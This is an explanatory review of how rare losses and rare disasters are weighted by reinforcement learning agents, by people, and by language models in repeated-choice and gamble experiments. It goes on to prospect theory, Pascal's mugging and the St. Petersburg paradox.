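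A common correction gives these extra samples less weight, so that the updates stay unbiased. When Saxena and Scheinker applied it in full, the results matched those of random sampling, so the benefit came from deliberately overweighting rare events. Their method also works only for events that look unusual, and a disaster that looked like an ordinary run would get little extra weight. In their analysis, if half of each batch comes from random sampling, an event five standard deviations from the routine can appear at most 13.5 times as often as it otherwise would, however rare it is.

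*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes the same problem in driving agents, whose risk signal is usually near zero with occasional spikes. Its remedy is to replay the outcomes that the agent predicted least accurately.

Developers can also change the size of a loss. Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties in replayed captures by 200, and the agents then explored more widely and followed the walls more. This change and a penalty for uncertainty about which action was best together raised the overlap between the places that agents and mice visited from 21% to 86%. But such changes alter the agent's objective, so more caution afterwards does not show that the agent had underweighted captures.

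If the record contains too few disasters, developers can simulate more or use a statistical model to estimate how bad they could be. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) took the second approach with networks that hedge financial risks in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*. The researchers fitted a curve to the largest losses and trained the networks to reduce the risk that the curve implied. In normal conditions, these networks hedged much like networks trained on the raw losses, but they lost less in extreme scenarios.

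Language models usually learn from rewards without keeping an estimate for each option. Their training often compares several attempts at the same problem. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, point out that training can reinforce only the correct answers that appear in a group of attempts, so rare correct answers can become rarer even as the model gets more answers right overall. Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, counter a related problem by giving rare, highly rewarded attempts more weight. Both papers are about rare successes, but a group of attempts can also miss a rare disaster. If the disaster happens in one attempt out of 100, 92% of groups of eight will contain no example of it.

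*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows that if the reward is 0 except when an event of probability ε occurs, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single attempt's contribution to the update is at most √ε. This limit applies to penalties as well as rewards. For a 1-in-100 event, it is 0.1. A larger penalty does not raise the limit, because it increases the signal and the noise equally. Developers need more examples of the event or some other source of information about it.

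The running-average learner in the first example treats every round as the same, but a large network receives information about its situation. If certain signs precede a disaster, the network may learn to avoid the risky option only when they appear. After a loss, it may also become more cautious in situations it has never met, or lose its caution when training on something else changes the same parameters.

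People keep learning from their losses, but developers often fix a model's parameters before deploying it. If they stopped training the learner in the first example at a random round, there would be about a 68% chance that it preferred the risky option. In that case, it would keep choosing that option after every later loss.

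## Language models that choose a hundred times and see the payoffs

A language model with fixed parameters can still respond to a loss that appears in its prompt. Horowitz and Plonsky measured how two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, did this in the kind of repeated-choice task that Barron and Erev had given people. They chose these models partly for their low cost, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

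Each model chose between options A and B for 100 rounds with full feedback, and could answer only with a single letter. The chat version kept past rounds in the conversation, while the list version repeated them in each new prompt. Horowitz and Plonsky ran each combination of model and version 40 times on each of four tasks. They also recruited 110 people online. Each person did one task, and collecting more points raised their chance of a £0.50 bonus.

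The table shows the share of choices that went to option B.

| Task | Option A | Option B | GPT, chat | GPT, list | Gemini, chat | Gemini, list | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss | 0 for sure | 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise −10 | 82% | 90% | 85% | 74% | 71% |
| Rare gain | 0 for sure | −1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 10 | 49% | 33% | 14% | 16% | 28% |
| Paying together | 6 or 0, equally likely | 8 or 0, paying in the same rounds as A | 59% | 77% | 67% | 96% | 91% |
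| Paying in turn | 6 or 0, equally likely | 9 or 0, paying only when A does not | 51% | 53% | 50% | 61% | 65% |

In the rare-loss task, option B has an expected value of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, slightly worse than the sure 0, yet both the models and the people mostly chose it. In the rare-gain task, B is worth 0.1 on average, yet both mostly avoided it. Both groups chose as if they gave the rare payoff too little weight, and in the rare-loss task this tendency was stronger in the models than in people. It persisted with practice. People and Gemini with the list chose B somewhat less often by the end of the rare-loss task, but both still favoured it in the last 20 rounds.

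### One round of caution

The models and people have similar averages, but their choices differ from round to round. The models rarely gambled in the round right after a loss of 10, but one round later they gambled almost as often as if the loss had not happened. People instead showed the delayed wave described earlier.

The size of the models' reaction can be estimated from a rule that Horowitz and Plonsky used for comparison, which always picks whichever option paid more in the previous round. In the rare-loss task, this "best last time" rule gambles unless the gamble has just lost. Suppose a player gambles in a share x of the rounds that follow a gain and a share y of those that follow a loss. Losses come in a tenth of rounds, so the player gambles in 0.9x + 0.1y of all rounds and agrees with the rule in 0.9x + 0.1(1 − y). Subtracting the first from the second leaves

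0.1 × (1 − 2y)

GPT-4o mini with the list gambled in 90% of rounds and agreed with the rule in 98%. The difference of 0.08 makes y about 0.1, so the model gambled in about 10% of rounds after a loss, compared with 99% after a gain. For the other three combinations, the estimate after a loss is between 5% and 15%. People gambled in about 70% of rounds after a loss, close to their overall rate. Rounding in the published percentages could move each estimate by about 5 percentage points.

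This caution does little good. The rounds are independent, so a loss is no more likely in the next round than in any other, and the model has usually gone back to gambling by the time another loss occurs.

These models were therefore only partly insensitive to a rare loss they had experienced. They ignored it in most rounds but overreacted to it in one. An agent that followed the rule exactly would take the shortcut with the 200-point loss in 99% of runs and decline it once after each accident. A developer would find this agent cautious if they tested it right after an accident, but reckless two runs later. An experiment with a single choice per history, such as the one by Ge and colleagues, can't show a reaction fading because it has no later rounds.

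The models behaved as if their learning rate for the running value discussed earlier were close to 1, as Spektor and Wulff had proposed for a minority of people.

### Three rules for comparison

Horowitz and Plonsky compared the choices with two other simple rules. "Win-stay, lose-shift" repeats the previous choice if it paid a positive amount and otherwise switches, whatever the other option would have paid. "Best average" picks the option with the higher average payoff so far, as someone who made full use of the record would. The table shows how often choices matched each rule, averaged over the four tasks.

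| Rule | GPT, chat | GPT, list | Gemini, chat | Gemini, list | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best last time | 78% | 82% | 91% | 84% | 67% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 88% | 71% | 76% | 62% | 50% |
| Best average | 51% | 61% | 57% | 67% | 65% |

The rule "best last time" fits three of the four combinations best. The fourth, GPT-4o mini in the chat version, is closer to win-stay, lose-shift. In the rare-gain task, neither a sure 0 nor −1 is a win, so a player following win-stay, lose-shift switches in almost every round and chooses the gamble about 53% of the time. The model's choices agreed with that rule 92% of the time. Its 49% in this task, which looks like the least biased figure in the row, therefore probably reflects alternating between the options, not giving the rare gain more weight.

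Gemini with the list is a different kind of exception. When the two options paid together, both paid 0 in half of the rounds, and those rounds gave no reason to prefer either option. Gemini still chose the better option 96% of the time, so it must have used information from earlier rounds. It used the record much less in the rare-loss task.

None of the rules describes people well. In the rare-loss task, people were more likely to switch after the gamble's outcome was a loss, whichever option they had chosen. Those who had gambled switched away 33% of the time after losing 10, compared with 22% after a gain. Those who had played safe switched to the gamble 58% of the time after seeing that it would have lost them 10, compared with 48% when it would have won. Caution could explain the first difference but not the second. Surprises seem to make people change what they are doing, even when the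 surprise is a reason not to. Horowitz and Plonsky did not find this pattern in the models, and suggest that language models have no expectations that an outcome could violate. That explanation is doubtful, because a model trained to predict text assigns a probability to whatever comes next, including a payoff.

Their explanation for the focus on the last round also starts from text prediction. In ordinary conversation, the latest sentence is usually more useful for predicting the next word than one from fifteen sentences ago, so a model may treat old payoffs as stale. Another possible reason is that these models answered with a single letter, which left them no room to write out an average. The models may also be able to work out an average but not use it when they choose. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) discuss a "knowing-doing gap", in which models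 fail to act on knowledge they have.

If models do poorly because they have too little room to reason before answering, models that reason at length should do better. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* found that extended reasoning made models much better at drawing conclusions from evidence, but only modestly better at choosing which evidence to collect. A reasoning model might therefore average past payoffs correctly when it has full feedback, but still stop trying an option too soon when it has only partial feedback.

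### Newer models that rarely switch

Later experiments on repeated choice found almost the opposite of a sharp reaction to the last loss. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose between two planets for 100 rounds, with 200 runs per condition. Each prompt listed the earlier rounds but showed only the chosen planet's payoff.

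People in an earlier study split their choices evenly between the two planets when each paid 100 coins a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. With the least random of four settings, the models switched after only 3% to 9% of the rounds that paid nothing. In at least 90% of runs, they chose one planet at least 80% of the time. They almost always began with the planet named first and tended to stay with it after an early win. Staying didn't lower their expected winnings, since the planets were equally good, but it gave them little information about the other planet.

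The same researchers then let the odds change. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 played 250 rounds in which each choice won or lost 100 coins. One planet might win 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds evened out or reversed without notice. The researchers had told the models that the odds could change.

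| | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old favourite after a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20 to 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% to 24% | 7 to 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% to 24% | 7 to 11 |
| People | 50% | 3 |

After a win, all three models repeated their choice more than 93% of the time. Their reluctance to switch after a loss was partly sensible, because even the better planet lost one time in five. When the changes came in random order, Gemini won about 136 of the 250 rounds, almost as many as people did (137). But staying with the planet they had previously favoured for 20 rounds or more clearly reduced the models' wins. DeepSeek-V3.2 won only 84 rounds when the changes followed a fixed cycle.

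Newer models may react less to recent payoffs, but differences between the tasks could also explain the contrast. Horowitz and Plonsky's models saw after every loss that the other option would have paid 0. A model that chose the wrong planet saw only that it had lost, not that the other planet would have done better. The loss of 10 was also rare and ten times the usual gain, whereas losses on the planets were common and the same size as wins. No experiment has separated these explanations by giving newer models a rare, large loss with full feedback.

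In both planet studies, the researchers fitted running-value models to the choices. For the tasks with fixed odds, typical learning rates fell between 0.09 and 0.33, far below the value near 1 that Horowitz and Plonsky's results suggest. These estimates may be unreliable because the fitted models have no term for a habit of repeating the previous choice, and Erev and colleagues showed with simulated players that such a habit can badly distort a learning rate.

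### Rare penalties in the Iowa Gambling Task

The Iowa Gambling Task, a standard psychological test, more closely resembles a choice that risks a rare disaster. A player draws repeatedly from four decks. Decks A and B pay more per card than C and D, but their large penalties lead to a net loss in the long run, while C and D produce a net gain. Within each pair, the second deck (B or D) has rarer but larger penalties.

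*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 120 people and five models, two of them reasoning models (o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1), on 80 rounds of a reworded version of the task. Every prompt listed the earlier rounds, and the models gave a short reason before each choice. In the last ten rounds, people still drew from the bad decks 38% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and less than 5% for the other four models.

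Those four models had therefore nearly stopped choosing deck B, even though its penalties were rare. The instructions helped, since they told both people and models that some decks were worse and that avoiding them was the way to win. The penalties also had to appear within 80 rounds for anyone to learn from them, so the task provides little evidence about losses as rare as one in a thousand.

Li and colleagues also estimated how long past payoffs kept their influence, with a rule that updates the value of each deck in every round:

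new value = A × old value + worth of the latest payoff, if the player drew from that deck

Here A, the share of the old value that survives each round, averaged 0.71 for people and between 0.86 and 0.99 for the models. After ten rounds, a penalty would keep about 3% of its original effect on a person, 22% on GPT-4o and 88% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. By this measure, the models had longer memories than people. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are larger relatives of the two models that Horowitz and Plonsky tested, so the age of the models alone cannot explain the difference between the studies, but asking for a reason before each choice might.

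The two good decks, C and D, were equally profitable, but penalties were rarer in D, so someone who gave rare penalties too little weight would prefer it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew from D in 88% of the last ten rounds, and GPT-4o and Gemini also leaned toward D. The two reasoning models preferred C, with o4-mini choosing it 80% of the time. Underweighting could explain the preference for D but not the preference for C. A model could also have settled on either deck by chance and had no reason to switch.

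Text unrelated to the payoffs can also change how much a penalty affects an agent's choices. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had small open models imagine an emotional scene before playing. The scenes made no significant difference on average, but in some combinations of model and agent design, a scene that evoked anger made the agent less sensitive to penalties and quicker to settle on a few decks. The main measure compared good decks with bad ones, so it does not show whether rare penalties lost more influence than frequent ones.

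### Lessons written after a single failure

Many agents now keep written notes between tasks, so past outcomes can also influence later choices through those notes. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this on 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In each of 256 invented situations, an agent had two tools for a routine job. A log of at least 180 runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

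A model first read an account of a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the news of the failure and the lesson, and picked a tool for the next run. It picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson and the session still knew about the failure. These models hardly reacted to the last outcome when they had a summary of the whole record, but a lesson that a model had written from that outcome could outweigh hundreds of recorded runs.

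The effect varied widely between models. It was clear in six, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, and small or absent in the five from Anthropic and OpenAI. The lesson raised the rate of bad choices by about 4 points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, compared with 18 when it did not. Without that statement, switching was not clearly a mistake, because a recent failure might have meant the tool was broken.

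The wording of the instruction for writing lessons mattered too. The standard version, taken from an existing memory system, differs depending on whether the model succeeded or failed. Nakayashiki also tried a single instruction for both cases, which invited the model to say if nothing needed to change. With this version, the rate of bad choices fell from 11.6% to 3.1%.

The failures in this experiment were fairly common, and each meant only that the job had to be repeated by hand. A lesson written after a rare disaster might be more forceful, and it could keep reminding an agent of the disaster long after GPT-4o mini would have gone back to gambling. It would do this just as well if the disaster was unlikely ever to happen again.

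## Language models shown either the odds or a record of outcomes

To measure a gap between description and experience in a language model, an experimenter has to offer it the same gambles in both forms. Ge and colleagues did this with 20 models and 360 people in the United States. Each prompt asked for one choice between two gambles and gave either the odds or a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. Fourteen of the models were finished, and the other six were snapshots of Olmo 3 models saved partway through training.

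### Three pairs of gambles

All the questions came from three pairs of gambles. Any remaining probability gives 0.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values | Rarest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 with probability 0.33 | 96 with probability 0.34 | 33 and 32.64 | 100 (0.33) |
| 2 | 5,000 with probability 0.8 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 | 0 (0.2) |
| 3 | 7 with probability 0.1 | 4 with probability 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.8 | 7 (0.1) |

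The study also presented each pair as losses, which reverses which option is better. Under the 2004 experiment's cut-off of 0.2 for rare events, the first pair contains none. The rarest outcome in the study has a probability of 0.1, so it would appear about ten times in a history of 100 payoffs. A model that handles a loss this frequent well might still ignore one that appears only once in 100 payoffs.

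The researchers drew the histories at random, four of each length for each version of each pair. They also varied the order of the two options and the explanation they asked for (none, one sentence or a brief mathematical one). This produced 324 questions, which they asked every model ten times. Each human participant answered six questions and, like the models, read histories they had not drawn themselves.

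### Two clusters

The benchmark was an imaginary chooser that always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. For every question, Ge and colleagues calculated how often each model chose a given option. For the imaginary chooser, this share is always 0 or 1. They then correlated the shares across all the questions to measure how closely any two sets of choices agreed.

A correlation shows whether two sets of choices rise and fall together, but not by how much. A group that picked the better option only 51% of the time on every question would still correlate perfectly with the maximizer. Ge and colleagues therefore also compared the sizes of the differences, and usually reached the same conclusions.

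Because the histories are random, the worse option in the first pair has the better average in nearly half of them. A model that averaged perfectly could correlate strongly with the maximizer only if the maximizer also used the frequencies in each history. The high correlations below suggest that it did, in which case the models are not penalized for sampling error.

The leading commercial models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which Ge and colleagues call reasoning models, correlated between 0.86 and 1 with the maximizer. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, the conversational models, correlated below 0.5. Models correlated above 0.8 with others in their own group, and typically 0.6 or lower with those in the other group. The split persisted when the wording of the prompt changed slightly.

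Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models were less similar. People's choices correlated only 0.14 with the maximizer's, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. On a broader set of gambles, people might choose more like the maximizer.

The conversational models were also very sensitive to irrelevant details, such as which option came first. This sensitivity may explain some of their distance from the maximizer. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always named the first option would choose each gamble half the time and have zero correlation with the maximizer, regardless of how it processed the probabilities. The reasoning models were hardly affected by order or by the switch from gains to losses.

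### From odds to histories

All seven commercial models chose less like the maximizer when they read records of outcomes instead of odds. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conversational models changed much more, and their choices ended up closer to people's.

People did the opposite and matched the maximizer better when they read histories. Ge and colleagues think the reasoning models also looked more human with histories because people's choices had become more like the models'.

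A drop in correlation with the maximizer could come from underweighting rare events, overweighting them, preferring the first option or choosing inconsistently. So unlike the gap in the human meta-analysis, this description–history gap does not show whether rare events gained or lost influence.

Many models came closer to the maximizer with 100 payoffs than with 20. This is evidence against explaining the drop by the greater difficulty of counting payoffs in a list than reading a percentage, since longer lists should then do more harm. The lists were also far too short to exceed the amount of text the models can read at once.

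Doubt about the odds might produce the same pattern. Suppose a history of 20 payoffs matches the third pair exactly, with two 7s for option A and four 4s for option B. Klingebiel and Zhu's method for estimating probabilities from a sample gives chances of 3/22 and 5/22. Option A is then worth about 0.95 and option B about 0.91, so a careful reader would choose A, while the maximizer chooses B. With ten 7s and twenty 4s in 100 payoffs, the same method favours B. A reader who allowed for small samples would therefore disagree with the maximizer more often after short histories and would seem to overweight the rare 7. The study does not show that the conversational models did this, but some of their choices from histories may not have been mistakes.

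### Reasoning in training and in the answer

Comparing commercial models can't show what separates the two groups, because the models differ in too many ways. Open models allow a closer comparison, because developers often release several versions of the same model. Ge and colleagues compared an ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B with one trained for mathematics, and the ordinary versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo 3 7B with versions trained to reason at length. In all three comparisons, the reasoning version was much closer to the maximizer. Its choices from stated odds were also far more regular. A fitted version of prospect theory predicted them with a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the ordinary versions.

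Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning accounts for the difference. In snapshots of Olmo 3, the reasoning version already chose like a maximizer after the first stage of its later training, in which a model learns from example answers. The next two stages, which used preferences and rewards, had no systematic effect.

The same snapshots also complicate the conclusion. According to the appendix, the developers built the conversational Olmo 3 7B from the reasoning version as it stood after that first stage. The conversational model had therefore received reasoning training, but lost much of the behaviour when it was then trained on different examples. The behaviour may depend on whether a model works through the problem before it answers, which reasoning training encourages and other training can discourage.

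Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Sparks of Rationality*. They found that models satisfied the axioms of rational choice more often when they could think in writing before answering. With thinking enabled, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure amount, and its fitted weighting curve was close to a straight line.

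Other text in the prompt still affected the model's choices when it reasoned before answering. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when told to pretend to be afraid, however good the gamble was. It gambled more when told to pretend to be angry, even if the gamble lost on average. The model was partly following instructions, and some of its written reasoning worked out the better option and then considered what a frightened person would do.

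The open reasoning models also had much larger description–history gaps than the commercial ones. They chose almost like the maximizer when they read the odds, but most chose much less like it when they read histories. Even then, they were closer to it than the open conversational models were. Reasoning training alone is therefore not enough to make a model use a record as well as it uses stated odds.

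### Fitted weights

To explain the choices, Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory. The main version has separate parameters for how consistently the chooser responds to gains and to losses. The alternative has one parameter for consistency and another for how much more losses count than gains. Both use the 1992 weighting curve, in which an exponent g below 1 usually means that small probabilities get too much weight, and one above 1 that they get too little.

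| Estimated g | Odds, main version | Histories, main version | Odds, alternative | Histories, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 2.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2.10 |
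| People | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.83 |

In the main version, three of the four conversational models overweight small probabilities when they read histories, and give them more weight than when they read the odds. GPT-4.1 changes the most. Its estimated weight for a 0.1 chance rises from about 0.007 with stated odds to 0.16 with histories. This is the opposite of the usual human gap, which also appears in this study, where people's weight for a 0.1 chance falls from about 0.15 with stated odds to 0.12 with histories. The models' reversed gap resembles the one Glöckner and colleagues found in people who mostly chose between two risky options, as the models did in two of the three pairs here.

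The alternative version contradicts part of this. After seeing a history of outcomes, DeepSeek-Chat gives a 0.1 chance a weight of about 0.16 in the main version and 0.003 in the alternative, although both describe the same choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 has nearly accurate weights in the main version but strongly underweights in the alternative. Only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash overweight small probabilities after seeing histories in both versions.

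Even the result for GPT-4.1 is hard to interpret. With stated odds, the main version gives it a consistency of 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses, so its choices between losses were close to a coin toss and had almost no effect on g. With histories, its consistency is 0.01 for gains and 39 for losses. g therefore falls from 2.17, an estimate based almost entirely on choices about gains, to 0.74, an estimate based almost entirely on choices about losses. DeepSeek-Chat's consistency for losses is also 0.01 with histories, so its estimate of 0.72 is very weak evidence of how it would treat a rare loss.

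Three pairs of gambles are also too few to separate how a chooser weights probabilities from how it values payoffs. In one set of estimates, g is 0.81 and the chooser raises each payoff to the power 0.87. In another, g is 1.16 and the power is 1.33. The first set overweights a 0.1 chance and the second underweights it, but both favour the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs, so fitting a perfect maximizer could produce either set. GPT-5.1 was close to a perfect maximizer, and its main estimate of g, 0.81, lies outside its own 95% confidence interval of 1.14 to 1.22. The estimates near 1 for reasoning models that read histories are probably more reliable, because the frequencies varied between histories and gave the fit more information.

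The human estimates are no more certain. In the main version, the confidence interval for people who read the odds runs from 0.01 to 2.21, or from extreme distortion in one direction to severe underweighting in the other. The alternative estimate of 0.13 produces an implausible curve, which gives a 0.1 chance slightly more weight than a 0.2 chance and gives both a weight of about 0.01.

Ge and colleagues warn that their four-parameter model may not have a unique best fit and that some estimates hit the bounds they had set. They recommend relying on broad comparisons instead of exact values. They also say that three kinds of gamble are too few to show how order, format and explanation interact. Readers can therefore rely on the difference between the reasoning and conversational models, but not yet on the claim that conversational models overweight rare events in a record.

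### Why other studies disagree

Other researchers have tested prospect theory on language models using only stated odds, and have reached very different conclusions. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, with 256 attempts at each pair. As in the study by Ge and colleagues, no probability was below 0.1. The estimates of g ranged from 0.58 for a small Mistral model to 2.89 for GPT-5 Mini and 3.65 for Qwen2.5-7B. Prospect theory fit the choices of two of the seven models too poorly for their estimates to mean much.

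The researchers switched reasoning off in the open models and forbade GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash from calculating expected values, because people in the original experiments gave quick, intuitive answers. The study therefore measured how the models chose when they were not allowed to calculate. Reasoning models would normally calculate, and Ge and colleagues let theirs do so.

The estimates also depend on the choice of equations. For Qwen2.5-7B reading stated odds, Ge and colleagues estimated g at 0.75 with their main equations and 3.59 with their alternative equations, which are close to those Wang, Lin and colleagues used. The two studies' results for this model agree when the alternative equations are used but conflict completely when the main ones are.

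Stating the odds in words changed the estimates again. Wang, Lin and colleagues worked out what probability each model seemed to assign to phrases such as "very unlikely", then replaced the percentages with those phrases. When both lotteries used phrases, g rose from 0.58 to 1.33 for the Mistral model and fell from 0.87 to 0.66 for Qwen2.5-32B. Some of these lotteries made little sense. For one model, the two possible results of a single lottery became "likely" and "almost certain", although only one could happen.

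Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, used stories instead of bare gambles. Each story offered a choice of a sure gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, or presented the same numbers as losses prevented. In a story about a championship game, five models chose the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% of the time when the scores were level. This fits prospect theory's prediction that people gamble more to avoid losses. But in a story about changing careers, the models played safe more often when facing losses. Models with extended reasoning showed these effects as much as the others did.

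This is consistent with the finding that reasoning models maximize expected value, because all three options in Payne's stories have the same expected value. A model that maximizes expected value therefore has to use the story to choose between them. The difference need not be a bias, because a coach who is 15 points behind with two minutes left has a better reason to gamble than a coach whose team is level. When Payne removed the story and presented the problem in mathematical notation, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 almost always answered that the options were equal. When told to pick one anyway, they always picked the certain option. Payne did not estimate decision weights, and the least likely outcome in the experiment had a probability of 25%.

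Besides the card game described earlier, Li and colleagues had people and models bet on which of two colours of box hid a coin, with ten boxes in ratios from 6:4 to 9:1. The models chose the more common colour nearly every time, which is the right choice at every ratio, while people often did not. Curves fitted to the choices suggested that all five models underweighted unlikely colours, treating them as less likely than they were, and did so more than people. This apparent distortion of probability may instead reflect how consistently the models chose the better bet.

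In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested several newer models than Ge and colleagues had, using choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely, at 84% and 11%. When the two options had the same expected value, most models preferred the sure amount, as Payne's models had.

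Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each result would feel. The models often rated even a small win near the top of the scale when a prompt contained a single amount, but the two models tested with many amounts listed together gave ratings that rose almost in proportion to the money. The models' choices mostly did not follow the inflated ratings. But every gamble was an even bet for £12 or less, so the experiment does not show how these models would weigh a rare loss, whether they read its odds or saw it in a record of outcomes.

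## People and language models facing claims of enormous stakes

Most of the human experiments used rare events with probabilities between 0.025 and 0.2, and the studies that fitted decision weights to language models went no lower than 0.1. Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. Extending the fitted curves to a probability that small takes them far beyond the data and gives strange results.

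### Prospect theory near zero

When p is tiny, the denominator of the 1992 weighting function is almost exactly 1, so the weight of a prize is about p^0.61. The value function raises a gain of x dollars to the power 0.88. Suppose a ticket pays x dollars with probability 1/x. Its expected value is $1 whatever x is, but under prospect theory it is worth about

x^0.88 × (1/x)^0.61 = x^0.27

which grows without limit. Converting this back into a sure amount of money gives about $8 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, $69 for a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million, and $4,800 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of $1 trillion.

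The same formula makes Bostrom's mugger far more persuasive. Pascal calculated an expected return of 100 happy days. If happy days replace dollars in the formula, a chance of 10^−16 has a weight of 10^−9.76, and the promised 10^18 days have a value of 10^15.84. The product is 10^6.08, which is the value of about 8 million happy days for certain.

Someone who maximizes expected value finds a promise ten times as large no more attractive if they also think it ten times less likely, whereas someone who follows the curve would have to think it about 28 times less likely.

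In *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, Blavatskyy (2005) applied prospect theory to the lottery that had led Bernoulli to revise expected value. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The prize for toss n is 2^n dollars, with probability 1/2^n, so each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play. Expected utility can explain this. If the utility of a sum of money is its square root, the lottery's expected utility is about 2.41, the utility of $5.83.

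Prospect theory makes the value of the gamble infinite again. The value of the prize for toss n is 2^(0.88n), and its weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 2^(−0.61n). Each prize therefore adds about 21% more than the one before it (2^0.27 ≈ 1.21), and the sum grows without limit. Blavatskyy shows that the total is finite only if the exponent of the value function is smaller than that of the weighting function. Only two of the eight published sets of estimates in the paper meet this condition.

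One reply is that nobody can offer a lottery with an infinite expected value. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that excluding such lotteries keeps expected utility finite, as long as the utility function never gets steeper as money grows. But Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that prospect theory can assign infinite value even to a lottery with a finite expected value, because the weight it gives an unlikely outcome shrinks more slowly than the outcome's probability. At a probability of one in a million, the weight is about 220 times the probability. The value stays finite if the theory is changed to put an upper limit on the value function or to keep the weight in proportion to the probability near zero.

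These results concern a formula applied far outside the range in which Tversky and Kahneman vouched for its fit. The infinite values may show only that the curve has the wrong shape near its end.

### Ignoring the risk or paying too much

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people may either ignore very unlikely events or overweight them. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, found both responses in an experiment with real money. Participants bid for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 0.9 down to 0.01. The average bids were close to the expected loss except at 0.01, where the expected loss was 4 cents but some participants bid nothing and others bid much more.

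The split appeared again when the researchers raised the loss to $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds. But participants may have learned little from those rounds. If the loss had an independent 1% chance of occurring in each round, there was a 61% chance that it never occurred.

A weighting curve fitted to the average of such bids would describe hardly any of the people who made them. For example, the average could show moderate overweighting if half the group ignored the risk and the other half bid many times the expected loss.

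*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports a similar split for large sums and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous rather than exact, fewer people refused to pay, and those who would pay offered more.

Claims of enormous stakes usually leave out the odds too, so this result matches the direction of the first prediction. But the participants had reason to believe that the risk existed, whereas the target of a Pascal's mugging does not.

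### Language models and the St. Petersburg game

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. The prompt told the models to answer with only a number. The researchers tested two settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. At the lower setting, 25 models gave finite bids and the median bid was $20. At the higher setting, 26 did and the median was $10.

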